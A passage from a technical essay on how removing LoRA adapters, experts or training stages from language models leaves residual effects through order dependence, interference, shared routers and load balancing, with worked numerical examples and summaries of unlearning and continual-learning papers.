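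Never merging is the stronger reply because it avoids the rounding error and keeps every adapter separable. The overhead can be small. *The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (2026) keeps a 42 MB adapter beside a compressed model and reports no measurable slowdown. *Sol-H3* also leaves its adapter unmerged and speeds up the extra addition instead. The overhead can be larger in models that route each input to a few of many expert sub-networks. Hugging Face recommends merging for these models because its software computes the adapter for every expert, including those the input doesn't need. *dLoRA* likewise finds that keeping adapters unmerged isn't always the better choice, especially when request types are unevenly distributed.

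Lee and colleagues' method, LoGo, also deals with the leftover strengths. They trained 260 adapters for each of three base models. For each input, LoGo runs the model once with all 260 attached, scores each adapter by how strongly it responds, and combines the outputs of the 20 highest-scoring adapters. It recalculates the strengths for each input and needs no training of its own. If an operator deletes one adapter, another takes its place in the top 20, and the system behaves as if the deleted one had never been in the pool.

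The adapters that LoGo selects can still interfere with one another, as the two on the ReLU unit did without being merged. But this interference leaves no trace of the deleted adapter, as long as that adapter played no part in training the remaining ones.

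## Updates trained on top of other updates

Once the shop's engineers detach the refund adapter, the assistant runs on the base model plus the German adapter, a combination that nobody has trained or tested. The engineers trained the German adapter with the refund adapter attached, so every training step responded to errors the model made with both running. The German adapter's weights therefore differ from what they would have been without the refund adapter.

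Order dependence means that what an update learns depends on which other updates were active while it trained. Detaching those other updates doesn't remove the effect, because it is stored in the weights of the remaining adapter, which detaching doesn't change. Interference comes from combining finished adapters, so it ends when only one of them is left.

### What subtraction leaves behind

The error that training reduces is called the loss. Each step moves the weights downhill by the loss's gradient (its slope with respect to each weight) times a small number η, the learning rate. Suppose the weights start at θ0, update 1 moves them by Δ1, and update 2 then takes one step to lower its own loss, L2. The weights are now

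θ0 + Δ1 − η∇L2(θ0 + Δ1)

Subtracting Δ1 gives θ0 − η∇L2(θ0 + Δ1). Without update 1, the same step would have started from θ0 and ended at θ0 − η∇L2(θ0). Subtraction therefore leaves an error, or residual, of

−η[∇L2(θ0 + Δ1) − ∇L2(θ0)] ≈ −ηH2Δ1

H2 is the Hessian of L2, a table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The approximation is good when Δ1 is small. The residual is zero if moving along Δ1 leaves the second task's gradient unchanged, and it is large if L2 curves sharply in that direction.

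Suppose a model has a single weight θ and the second task's loss is L2 = (θ − 3)², which is lowest at θ = 3 and has gradient 2(θ − 3). The weight starts at θ0 = 0, update 1 adds Δ1 = 1, and the learning rate is η = 0.1. With update 1 applied, the gradient is −4, so one training step moves the weight from 1 to 1.4. Subtracting update 1 then leaves 0.4. Without update 1, the gradient would have been −6 and the step would have moved the weight from 0 to 0.6. The residual is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which equals −ηH2Δ1 exactly because H2 is 2 everywhere.

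More training makes the residual larger. After k steps it is −(1 − 0.8^k), which is about −0.89 after ten steps and approaches −1. At convergence, update 2 has moved the weight from 1 to 3, a change of +2. Subtracting update 1 then leaves the weight at 2 instead of 3, and the loss on the second task rises from 0 to 1. Update 2 is too small on its own because update 1 had already covered part of the distance. If update 1 had moved the weight in the opposite direction, with Δ1 = −1, update 2 would have been +4, and subtracting update 1 would have left the weight too high, at 4.

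If this model outputs θ, the interference between the two updates is exactly zero, so a test for interference would detect no problem. Conversely, two adapters trained separately on the bare base model have no order dependence but can still interfere.

### Subtracting recorded training steps

Researchers have tried to delete personal data from a model by subtracting the effects of individual training steps. In *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020) proposed that developers record which examples each training batch contains and how much each batch changes the weights. To delete an example, developers subtract the weight changes made by every batch that contained it. Graves and colleagues acknowledge that if a model trains on batches b0, b1 and b2 and the developer undoes b1, the result differs from the model that b0 and b2 alone would have produced, because b2 would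 have changed the weights differently without b1.

In their tests on image classifiers, accuracy stayed close to its original level when they removed 1% of the batches or fewer, then fell quickly as they removed more. A little more training restored it. Some of the drop comes from causes other than order dependence, since subtracting a batch also discards what the model learned from the other examples in it. This would explain why, according to *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024), the method does more damage with larger batches.

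Graves and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack, which predicts whether a given example was in the training data. It identified 97% of the targeted examples before the subtraction and none afterwards. But this doesn't measure how close the model's weights are to those of a model retrained without the data. In *Unrolling SGD*, Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021) measured that distance across 27 training set-ups. It had little correlation with a membership inference score (−0.29 on one set of images and −0.02 on another), so the attack can fail on a model whose weights are still far from the retrained model's.

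Thudi and colleagues also extended the residual from one step to a whole training run. Expanding the run around its starting weights gives two sums. The first contains only gradients computed at the starting weights, so the order of the steps doesn't matter and a developer can cancel one example's contribution by adding its gradient back. The second contains products of later steps' Hessians with earlier steps' gradients, which is the residual derived above, summed over every pair of steps. With one example per batch, computing the terms that involve a single example takes at least as much computation as training did. Larger batches reduce this computation relative to training, but it still has to cover every step of the run.

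They then removed the first batch of a run after training on later ones, and the distance from the retrained model grew with the number of later steps. Some of this growth may be noise, because rounding also makes two runs on identical data drift apart. Developers can reduce this distance if they plan ahead. Thudi and colleagues added a penalty that makes the weights move less during training, and for a text classifier the distance fell from 4.35 to 0.57 while accuracy stayed at 92%. Image classifiers lost more accuracy, with one model falling from 77% to 35% at the strongest setting.

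Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) write in *Revisiting the Past* that they know of no one who has applied amnesiac unlearning to a large language model. The obstacle is the size of the log, which needs a full set of weight changes for every step. For a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, that is 14 GB per step. An adapter file avoids this problem by storing the total change from one update in a few megabytes. The file records Δ1 exactly, but it doesn't record the residual, which is in the other updates.

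### Removing one stage of training from a language model

Rezaei and colleagues developed a way to estimate Δ1 when nobody stored it. They take a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before the unwanted data, fine-tune it on that data alone, and subtract the resulting change from the final model. In one test, they fine-tuned a 1-billion-weight Llama model on questions about 200 invented authors, trained it further on about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, and then used the method to remove a tenth of the authors.

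The model now avoided the true answer to 83% of the questions about those authors, the same share as a model never trained on them. But only 45% of its answers were judged closest to that second model's answers, compared with 98% for the second model itself. This gap probably exaggerates the damage, because the 98% comes from comparing the second model's answers with themselves. Two models that were never trained on an invented author would both have to guess, and they could easily guess differently.

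The order of training also affects removal by further training. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models with 1 to 14 billion weights on the same four datasets: general instructions, invented authors, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They placed the refusals first, second, third or last and kept the other three datasets in the same order. They then removed the refusals by gradient ascent, which means training the model to do worse on them. The resulting change in GSM8K accuracy varied by 24 points for Llama2-13B and 28 points for Qwen2.5-14B, depending on when the refusals had been trained.

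They also prove, for a simple linear model, that gradient ascent drives two models apart exponentially if they learned the same data in different orders, so at most one can end up close to the retrained model. Gradient ascent would magnify a difference between two random starting points in the same way, so the proof is less about order than it appears. It also doesn't cover methods that prepare for removal during training, such as storing an adapter separately. The result is more relevant to an engineer who tries to train the refund adapter's influence out of the German adapter without knowing how the German adapter was made.

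In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and unlearning method, removal was slowest when the refusals came last in training. Subtraction, by contrast, is exact when no training has followed the unwanted update, and becomes less exact with later training.

### Old adapters on a changed base

If order dependence were strong, we would expect adapters to break whenever the weights beneath them change. Developers have a practical reason to test this, because companies regularly release new versions of their base models and retraining every adapter is expensive. An adapter moved to a new version runs with a change it was trained without, which is the reverse of the mismatch after a removal. For a small change, the one-step residual is the same size in both cases.

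In *PortLLM* (2024), Khan, Li and colleagues trained adapters for the model Mistral-7B, then trained the base model further on OpenOrca, a collection of instructions, and attached the old adapters to the new base without adjusting them. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | New base alone | With old adapter | With newly trained adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 87.46 | 90.24 | 90.67 |
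| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 75.09 | 89.17 | 89.89 |
| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 75.06 | 85.01 | 86.05 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.16 | 41.32 | 34.95 |

The old adapter loses about a point at most, and on GSM8K it beats the new one by more than six.

Khan and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than their results. They call the difference between the old and new adapters negligible because the patched model's weights are 79 to 194 times larger overall. But adapters are small next to the base model, so even a large difference between two adapters could look negligible by this measure. The difference should be compared with the size of the adapter itself, which they don't report.

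Xu and colleagues got much worse results from the same procedure. They used LLaMA3.1-8B and also trained the base further on OpenOrca. With the old adapter, the new base scored 35.6% on 20News, a task of sorting texts into 20 topics, and 52.4% on MMLU. Adapters trained from scratch on the new base reached 76.2% and 81.4%.

Much of this loss came from the relative strengths of the two changes. When Xu and colleagues scaled the base's change by 0.6 and the adapter by 1.9, the 20News score rose to 77.2%, so the old adapter still contained what the task needed. On MMLU, the best setting they found was 0.3 and 1.8, which gave 73.4%. But a factor of 0.3 removes most of the change to the base, so the adapter was again applied to something close to its original base.

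It isn't clear why the two groups disagree. The choice of model probably isn't the reason, since Khan and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B and found that old adapters did about as well on the new base as on the old one. Xu and colleagues trained the base at twice the learning rate, which may have changed its weights more. Their tasks also depended more on the adapter. Without one, their models scored at about chance on all six tasks, whereas most of the bases in the table could already do much of what their tasks required. On this evidence, an adapter may work almost as well after its base changes or may lose half its accuracy, and an operator has to test it to find out.

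Repairing a damaged adapter can be much faster than replacing it. Xu and colleagues' full method starts from the rescaled mixture and trains it further. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it reached 91% accuracy in 8 hours, compared with 71 hours from scratch. But when an operator is removing a harmful update, the repaired adapter starts from weights that the harmful update helped to shape.

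### The dependency graph

An operator can track these dependencies with a graph in which each update is a point. An arrow runs from one update to another if the first was active while the second was being trained. In the shop's graph, arrows run from the refund adapter to the German adapter and to the router. Suppose that on day 25 the engineers also trained an adapter for complaints, with only the German adapter on. No arrow runs from the refund adapter to the complaints adapter, but the refund adapter shaped the German adapter, which shaped the complaints adapter. Removing the refund adapter is therefore a reason to recheck every update that its arrows lead to, directly or through other updates.

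Khan and colleagues' results suggest that many of these updates will still work. If the shop only cares about behaviour, it can test each one with the refund adapter off and retrain those that fail, following the arrows so that nothing trains on top of a part that is about to change. Under the never-happened standard, the shop has to retrain them all, even those that test well. Either way, it needs a record, made at the time of training, of which adapters were on, in which version and at what strength, because the finished weights don't contain this information.

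Engineers can avoid arrows between adapters by training each one on the bare base, but then no adapter learns to work alongside the others. The one-weight example shows the cost. The second task needs a weight of 3, and update 2 trains to convergence:

| How update 2 was trained | Weight with both updates on | Weight after removing update 1 |
|---|---|---|
| On top of update 1 | 3 | 2 |
| On the bare base | 4 | 3 |

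If a second update is trained on top of update 1, the weight is right until someone removes update 1. Training the second update on the base model alone avoids this problem, but the weight is then wrong while both updates are attached. A team that expects to remove adapters will often have good reason to train them separately and accept some loss in performance while they run together.

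## What orthogonal subspaces do and do not guarantee

Several research groups have tried to stop adapters from disturbing one another by confining each one to directions orthogonal to those of the others. Two lists of numbers are orthogonal if multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products gives zero. For lists of two numbers, the arrows they describe meet at a right angle, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) do. A subspace is the set of all lists one can make by scaling and adding a few lists, and two subspaces are orthogonal if every list in one is orthogonal to every list in the other. In a layer 4096 numbers wide, 512 adapters of rank 8 could each have a subspace orthogonal to all the rest.

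### Orthogonal weights, outputs and inputs

In an adapter BA, the rows of A are the input directions the adapter responds to. If an input x is orthogonal to all of them, Ax is zero and the adapter adds nothing. The columns of B are the directions in which the adapter can change the output. Orthogonality can therefore hold between two adapters' weights, between their outputs, or between one adapter's A and the inputs of another adapter's task, and each kind has different consequences.

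Suppose A1 = [1, 0] and A2 = [0, 1]. The rows are orthogonal, and so are the matrices B1A1 and B2A2, whatever B1 and B2 contain. But for the input x = (1, 1), both A1x and A2x equal 1, so both adapters respond. If B1 and B2 are the same column, the two adapters make the same change to the output.

If every column of B1 is orthogonal to every column of B2, the two adapters' outputs are orthogonal for every input. The next layer can still combine them. Suppose B1 is the column (1, 0), B2 is the column (0, 1), and for some input the adapters add exactly these vectors to a base output of zero. A ReLU unit in the next layer adds the two numbers and subtracts 1. It outputs 1 with both adapters and 0 with either one alone or neither, so the interference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

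This can't happen if adapter 2 outputs zero on all of task 1's inputs. If those inputs all have the form (c, 0), then A2x = 0 and adapter 2 adds nothing, whatever the later layers do. This condition depends on the data as well as the weights, so comparing two adapter files is not enough to verify it.

Orthogonal updates don't prevent order dependence either. Suppose the output is a single number, the base gives 0 for x = (1, 1), and adapter 1's update, (1, 0), adds 1. Engineers then train adapter 2, with adapter 1 on, for a task whose correct output is 3. Adapter 2 learns the update (0, 2), which adds 2, so when they detach adapter 1, the output is 2 instead of 3. The one-weight model had the same error, but here the two updates are orthogonal.

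### How four methods choose their subspaces

O-LoRA is the best-known method. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, designed it to reduce catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns tasks one after another. An older method allowed only weight changes orthogonal to the gradients of earlier tasks, but it had to store those gradients, which is impractical for large models. O-LoRA uses the earlier adapters as a stand-in for them. Each new task t gets a fresh adapter, the earlier adapters stay on but frozen, and training minimizes

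task loss + λ Σ ‖AᵢᵀAₜ‖², summed over all earlier tasks i

The double bars with the square mean the sum of all squared entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Wang and colleagues write an update as AB, so their A is the output-side matrix, which is B in h = Wx + BAx. *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) also describes O-LoRA as a penalty on the output side. But *Towards Continual Motion-Language Agents* (2026) applies the penalty to the input-side matrix. Only the output-side version pushes the outputs towards orthogonality, so an operator who reads that a model uses O-LoRA has to check which matrix the penalty covers.

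T5-large ended with an average accuracy of 75.8% on five text classification datasets with O-LoRA, 66.4% with the same series of adapters but no penalty on overlap, and 80.0% when trained on all the tasks together. The penalty reduces the damage to earlier tasks but doesn't eliminate it, because some overlap remains whenever it lowers the task loss enough to offset the penalty.

Liang and Li (2024), in *InfLoRA*, fix the input-side matrix before training and train only the output-side one. They record the inputs H that a layer receives on the new task and subtract the part that lies in the subspace of the old tasks' inputs. If the columns of M are orthogonal directions of length 1 spanning that subspace, this leaves

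H − MMᵀH

The r strongest directions in what remains become the rows of the new matrix. The new adapter then outputs only roughly zero on old tasks' inputs, because M leaves out the weaker input directions to make room for later tasks.

Liang and Li tested InfLoRA on an image classifier that learned 200 classes in 20 steps. Its final accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 56.2% when they chose the rows at random and 81.1% when the model learned all the classes together. InfLoRA protects the old tasks from the new adapter, but the old adapters can still act on the new task's inputs, and they stay active while the new adapter trains. So removing the newest adapter should do little harm to the older tasks, but removing the first may damage all the later ones.

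*LoRI* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) freezes A at random values and trains only B, with 90% of B's entries fixed at zero. To choose the other 10%, it trains B once, finds the largest entries across all layers, then resets B and trains only those positions. Random directions in a wide layer are nearly orthogonal. At a width of 4096, the cosine between two of them, which is 0 for orthogonal directions and 1 for identical ones, is typically about 1/64. LoRI adapters therefore have nearly orthogonal weights. However, a random A has no connection to the data, so on average it responds as strongly to another task's inputs as to its own, and any difference in effect has to come from B.

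In the LoRI experiments, merged adapters performed nearly as well as ordinary adapters running one at a time. For applications that need strong safety guarantees, though, the paper recommends training an adapter on safety data first and then continuing to train it on each task, rather than merging in a safety adapter. Every task adapter then includes the safety training, which nobody can detach separately.

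Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Unraveling LoRA Interference*, go after the unwanted output directly. When a merged model processes an input h1 from task 1, adapter 2 adds B2A2h1, which changes the answer that adapter 1 alone would have given. Their method, OSRM, collects sample inputs H1 from task 1 at each layer and starts adapter 2's training from the A2 that solves

minimize ‖A2H1ᵀ‖² subject to A2A2ᵀ = I

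The constraint makes the rows of A2 orthogonal and of length 1, which rules out the useless solution A2 = 0. The best A2 consists of the r directions in which task 1's inputs are weakest. Real inputs usually have some component in every direction, so the minimum is above zero.

Two shortcuts weaken the result further. With several tasks, Zhang and Zhou replace each task's sample inputs with their average to save memory, but a matrix can be exactly orthogonal to these averages and still give nonzero outputs for the individual inputs. They also let A2 change during training, because freezing it made the adapter worse at its own task. A2 changed by up to about 14%. On eight language tasks with the model RoBERTa-large, OSRM raised a merged model's average score from 70.0 to 76.6. Separate models averaged 88.1, so OSRM closed a little over a third of the gap.

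Most of the 2026 successors are also designed to preserve what a model has learned, and some make removal harder. *Making LoRA Identifiable* (2026) consolidates all tasks into a single adapter. *Towards Continual Motion-Language Agents* merges each adapter into the base model and then discards the adapter. *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA* (2026) proposes merging orthogonal updates so that no router is needed.

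### Strict orthogonality in an image generator

Since these methods all leave some overlap, disappointing results could mean that the adapters weren't orthogonal enough. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, tested this by making the outputs exactly orthogonal. Their method, orthogonal Monte Carlo dropout, randomly assigns each entry of a layer's output to at most one adapter and sets the other adapters' contributions to that entry to zero. It then scales up the remaining contributions to keep the average size the same. Suppose two adapters output (2, 4, 1, 3) and (1, 5, 2, 2), and the first is assigned the first and third entries and the second the other two. After doubling, they contribute (4, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 10, 0, 4), which are orthogonal because no entry is nonzero in both.

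The experiment used SDXL, an image generator, with a separate adapter for each of 30 concepts. Each merging method produced four images for each of the 435 pairs of concepts, or 1,740 in total. Five people judged which of two images better represented both concepts. A majority preferred the direct merge, which simply adds the adapters, to the orthogonal merge in 81.3% of comparisons.

This doesn't show that orthogonality made the images worse. Zhang and colleagues also tested ordinary dropout, which discards entries at random without keeping the adapters apart, and people preferred the direct merge to ordinary dropout in 84.0% of comparisons. Both forms of dropout lowered image quality. Comparing the two forms isolates the effect of orthogonality, and people chose the orthogonal version 52.7% of the time, close to an even split. CLIP scores, which measure similarity in content, were between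 0.91 and 0.93 for every pair of methods, but they compare one method's images with another's, so they don't measure how well either method represented the intended concepts.

The adapters in SDXL add BAx to a layer's output just as they do in a language model, so the result is evidence against any general claim that orthogonal outputs keep adapters' effects separate, but it can't show how much adapters in a language model would interfere. A picture of two concepts requires both adapters to contribute at once. Viewers also may not notice small changes in a picture, whereas a small shift in a language model's probabilities can turn a shop assistant's "No" into a "Yes". The study also didn't test what happens to one concept when the other concept's adapter is removed.

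### A sufficient condition for independent removal

An operator can remove any adapter without affecting the other adapters' tasks if three things hold:

1. On inputs from any other task, the adapter outputs zero at every layer.
2. This remains true under every combination of attached adapters.
3. Engineers trained each adapter without the others active.

Adapter 1 adds zero at every layer on an input from task 2, so detaching it does not change the answer. The two adapters were trained separately, so adapter 2's weights are also the same as if adapter 1 had never existed.

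Running each task's test inputs twice, once with no adapters and once with only that task's own adapter, can replace testing every combination of adapters. If all the other adapters would output exactly zero in both runs, attaching any of them doesn't change what later layers receive. Ten adapters need 20 runs, rather than a test of all 1,023 combinations. This shortcut fails if the outputs are merely small, because a small shift in one layer changes the inputs to the next.

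Separate training has to be its own requirement, because an adapter that outputs zero can still affect how others train. Training adjusts earlier layers according to how small changes in their activations would affect the final output. With A1 = [1, 0] and the input (0, 1), adapter 1 outputs zero, but its output would change if an earlier layer slightly raised the input's first entry. Adapter 1 can therefore alter the training of an adapter in that earlier layer.

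| Method | Output on other tasks' inputs | When other adapters come or go | Separate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-LoRA | No requirement | No guarantee | No |
| InfLoRA | Near zero, for earlier tasks only | Directions chosen with all earlier adapters on | No |
| LoRI | No requirement | No guarantee | Yes, when merging |
| OSRM | Reduced | Directions chosen with no adapters on | Yes |
| Orthogonal Monte Carlo dropout | Orthogonal, but not zero | Orthogonal in every combination | Yes |

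None of the methods meets the whole condition, and for some pairs of adapters an operator wouldn't want to meet it. When a customer asks about a refund in German, the input belongs to both the refund task and the German task, and the shop wants both adapters to act on it.

### Whether approximate orthogonality is enough

Defenders of these methods can argue that the condition is stricter than necessary, since O-LoRA and OSRM do reduce measured interference and an operator who only cares about behaviour can tolerate a small change. They also have some theoretical support. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) reports that earlier work on linear models found negligible forgetting when tasks are orthogonal or nearly so. But that result concerns the tasks' data, and orthogonal adapters don't make the data orthogonal.

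A weaker requirement, which *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) calls weight disentanglement, also fits this reply well. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) defines it to mean that the combined model's output on one task's inputs depends only on that task's update, however strongly the others are applied, and that its output on inputs outside all the tasks equals the base model's. This concerns only the final output, so individual layers may change as long as the changes cancel. The 2023 paper found that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, came close to meeting the requirement when its weights stayed near their original values. If the requirement is met, removing one update leaves the model's output on the other tasks unchanged, but it doesn't undo any influence that update had on the others' training.

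A removal test in *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) favours the defenders of isolated updates. The researchers took seven image models with the same architecture but different original training, trained one adapter for each on the same task, and applied the sum of all seven adapters to every model. Over eight tasks, average accuracy was 59.85% without adapters, 90.34% with the model's own adapter and 90.06% with the sum. When they left the model's own adapter out of the sum, accuracy fell to 59.91%, so the other six together had almost no net effect.

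But those six adapters were made for other models, while the shop's adapters all share one base. The average cosine between adapters for different models was about 0.001, compared with 0.42 between two adapters trained on the same model and task from different random starting points. Watanabe and colleagues also warn that a low cosine doesn't establish independence and that weak effects may add up. If 100 adapters each shift an output by 1% of its size, the total shift is about 10% when they point in unrelated directions and 100% when they all point the same way.

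Adapters trained separately on a shared base gave a different result. In *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained each adapter to make the model forget one set of information. When they left one adapter out of the merge, the model still partly forgot what that adapter targeted, because the others suppressed some of the same answers. They regard part of this overlap as useful and argue against enforcing complete orthogonality. The result meets the never-happened standard, because the other adapters were trained without the missing one active and would have had the same effect if it had never existed. But an operator who expected the base model's answers to return would not get them.

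O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested the penalty itself most directly for language models, in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*. They taught Qwen3-4B 20 invented facts in sequence, adding one adapter per fact, with and without an input-side O-LoRA penalty. The penalty reduced the average overlap between the adapters' subspaces from 0.0076 to 0.0029, where 0 means orthogonal and 1 means identical. Accuracy on questions that required using the earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, a difference too small to establish a gain from three runs. The adapters barely overlapped even without the penalty, so it had little to remove, and most of the forgetting must have come from something else. They used a much weaker penalty than the original O-LoRA experiments, but they chose its strength in a preliminary test.

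Rahimi Azghan, Gudur and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-LoRA*, attribute O-LoRA's remaining forgetting to applying every adapter to every input. Their method estimates which task an input belongs to and weights the adapters accordingly. On one sequence of 15 language tasks, O-LoRA scored 17.2 on a measure of forgetting, InfLoRA 8.0 and their method 0.01. Their adapters also use an orthogonality penalty, so the improvement doesn't come from selection alone. Still, an adapter with zero weight on an input can't change the answer to that input, whether or not it is orthogonal to the others.

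## Shared routers and normalization statistics

In many systems, a shared router sets how much weight each adapter gets on a given input, and it stays in place when an operator removes an adapter. Some networks also store averages of past activations that every adapter relies on. Both the router and these averages can retain a removed adapter's influence, even if engineers trained the adapters separately.

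Routers are most common in mixture-of-experts models, where each layer has several sub-networks, called experts, and the router sends each token to a few of them. The arithmetic is the same when the experts are adapters. The router usually computes a score s for each expert by multiplying the input by a row of learned numbers. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

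weight of expert i = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

The layer outputs the weighted sum of the experts' outputs. To save computation, most models run only the k experts with the highest scores (top-k routing), and many recompute the softmax over those k alone. Suppose three experts get scores of 2, 1 and 0:

| Expert | Score | Weight if all three run | Weight if the top two run | Weight after removing expert 1 |
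|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.665 | 0.731 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 0.245 | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.269 |

If all three experts were running, removing expert 1 roughly triples the weights of the other two. With top-two routing, expert 3 goes from not running on this input to having a weight of 0.269. These changes are large, but the model would have used the same weights if expert 1 had never existed, provided that nobody trained the router or the other experts with expert 1 present.

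Adding an expert can also change a model's answers on old classes, even when the old experts are frozen. *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in image classifiers that get a new expert for each new group of classes. The router starts sending images from old classes to the new experts. To limit this, the method stores each old class's average routing weights and penalizes the router for departing from them, with a target of zero for every expert added later. This should make the newest expert easy to remove, but removing an older one is harder because the stored targets for later classes may still give it weight.

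### Routers trained with the removed expert

The shop's engineers tuned their router on live traffic while the refund adapter was among its choices. To see what this does to the scores of the other adapters, suppose the three experts in the table output 10, 4 and 1. With all three running, the combined output y is 7.72. If expert i's score rises slightly, y changes at a rate of

weightᵢ × (outputᵢ − y)

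For expert 2 this is 0.245 × (4 − 7.72) = −0.91. Without expert 1, y is 3.19 and the rate is 0.731 × (4 − 3.19) = +0.59. If a higher output would reduce the loss, the router therefore learns to lower expert 2's score when expert 1 is present and to raise it when expert 1 is absent. Deleting expert 1 afterwards leaves expert 2 with a score that moved in the wrong direction. Expert 3 doesn't run under top-two routing, so the router learns nothing from this input about how useful expert 3 would have been.

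*Is Retraining-Free Enough?* (Hyeon and Do, 2026) studied shrinking models by reducing the number of experts while leaving the router unchanged, for example by cutting Qwen3-30B from 128 experts per layer to 80. The deeper the layer, the less the shrunken models' choices of experts matched the original's. A missing expert in one layer changes the input to the next layer, whose router then scores even the surviving experts differently. *SAME* (2026), which studied models that learn a series of tasks, also concludes that routing drifts more in deeper layers. In similar experiments, *PASs-MoE* (2026) found that larger drift coincided with lower accuracy on old tasks, but the experts were changing too, so the router may not be the only cause.

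Hyeon and Do repaired much of the damage by training only the router, which holds about 0.04% of Qwen3's weights, to match the original model's next-token probabilities. This took about two hours and raised most benchmark scores. It helped much less with Mixtral, which has 8 large experts per layer and runs 2 of them. Hyeon and Do attribute this partly to the number of choices available to the router, which is 28 pairs of experts in Mixtral and about 1.4 trillion sets of 8 from 128 in Qwen3.

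After a rollback, this repair could bring back the problem, because the original model still contains the removed expert and the router learns to imitate the behaviour the operator wanted to remove. If the shop used it, the router would learn from the assistant that promised refunds for opened software. The engineers need to use a teacher without the refund adapter or retrain the router on data for the remaining tasks. Restoring the copy of the router from before day 1 isn't enough, because it has no scores for the German adapter.

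### Experts designed to be dropped

Operators of some recent language models can drop an expert without retraining the router. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) wanted owners of private datasets to be able to contribute to a model and withdraw later. They trained a model on public text, froze it, and trained a separate expert on each of seven other datasets, including news, mathematics and Reddit posts. They trained each expert alongside only the frozen public expert, and its row of the router against only the frozen public row. They assemble the full model by stacking the rows, and drop an expert by deleting its row and its weights.

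No router row depends on any of the other private experts, so deleting an expert and its row leaves exactly the same router as if that expert had never been added. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks. The decline in news writing probably could not have been large, because the public model alone scored 76.0 out of 100 on that task, compared with 80.7 for the full model.

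This separation lowers performance somewhat. An optional last step tunes all the rows together on public text that resembles the private datasets, raising the average benchmark score from 51.3 to 52.4. But each row then depends on every expert that was present during the tuning. An operator who wants clean removal has to either skip this step or repeat it after each removal.

Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended the approach to the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. They found that they couldn't keep all the shared layers frozen, because an expert for tool use scored only 20.3 on its own task that way, compared with 46.4 when the layers that read and produce tokens were also trained. They therefore trained some shared layers along with each of four experts, averaged the resulting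 versions of those layers, and trained one router on data from all four domains.

Deleting one of these experts leaves behind a quarter of its changes to the shared layers and a router trained with it. If the engineers have kept the separate versions of those layers, they can redo the average without the deleted expert and retrain the router, which needs only 5% of the fine-tuning data.

Morrison and colleagues don't report removing an expert, but they did build the model up one expert at a time. Their four-expert model therefore shows what a clean removal of the fifth, the safety expert, should produce. (The count includes one expert that preserves the original model.)

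| Model | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| Four experts, without safety | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 |
| All five experts | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |

Without the safety expert, the safety score is still far above the original model's 51.3, mostly because the other experts also trained on general instruction data. A tester who expected the score to return to 51.3 would wrongly conclude that the removal had failed.

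Leaving experts out without retraining the router may do much more damage. The full model runs all five experts on every token. When Morrison and colleagues ran only the four that the router scored highest, the overall score fell from 49.1 to 48.2. With three, it fell to 36.8, and the mathematics score dropped from 56.2 to 19.5. The router could still choose among all five experts, so this didn't quite remove any, but it suggests that they had come to depend on running together.

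*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) addresses this by training a model to work with fewer experts from the start. For each training document, it averages the router's weights over all the tokens and restricts the document to the experts with the highest averages. The size of this pool varies at random from document to document. After training, keeping only the 25% of experts most relevant to a domain lowers accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and keeping 12.5% lowers it by about 3. The same cuts lower the accuracy of an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with the same architecture by about 10 and 15 points. The full EMO model scored 0.8 to 1.9 points below the ordinary one on four of five benchmark groups.

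Dropping an expert from EMO doesn't necessarily remove what it contributed, even though the model tolerates missing experts. All the experts trained together, so the remaining ones would have been different without it. Wang and colleagues suggest that in apps for children, operators could switch off experts associated with gambling or adult content. Their experiments test whether the wanted abilities survive, without checking whether the unwanted ones remain.

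Most mixture-of-experts training also links the experts through a load-balancing penalty, which discourages the router from overusing a few of them:

penalty = n Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is its average weight. With two experts used equally, the penalty is 2(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1. If one expert gets every token, with an average weight of 0.9, the penalty is 2(1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1) = 1.8. When one expert is popular, training therefore pushes some inputs towards the others. They learn from those inputs and keep what they learned after the popular expert is removed.

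### Edits stored under keys

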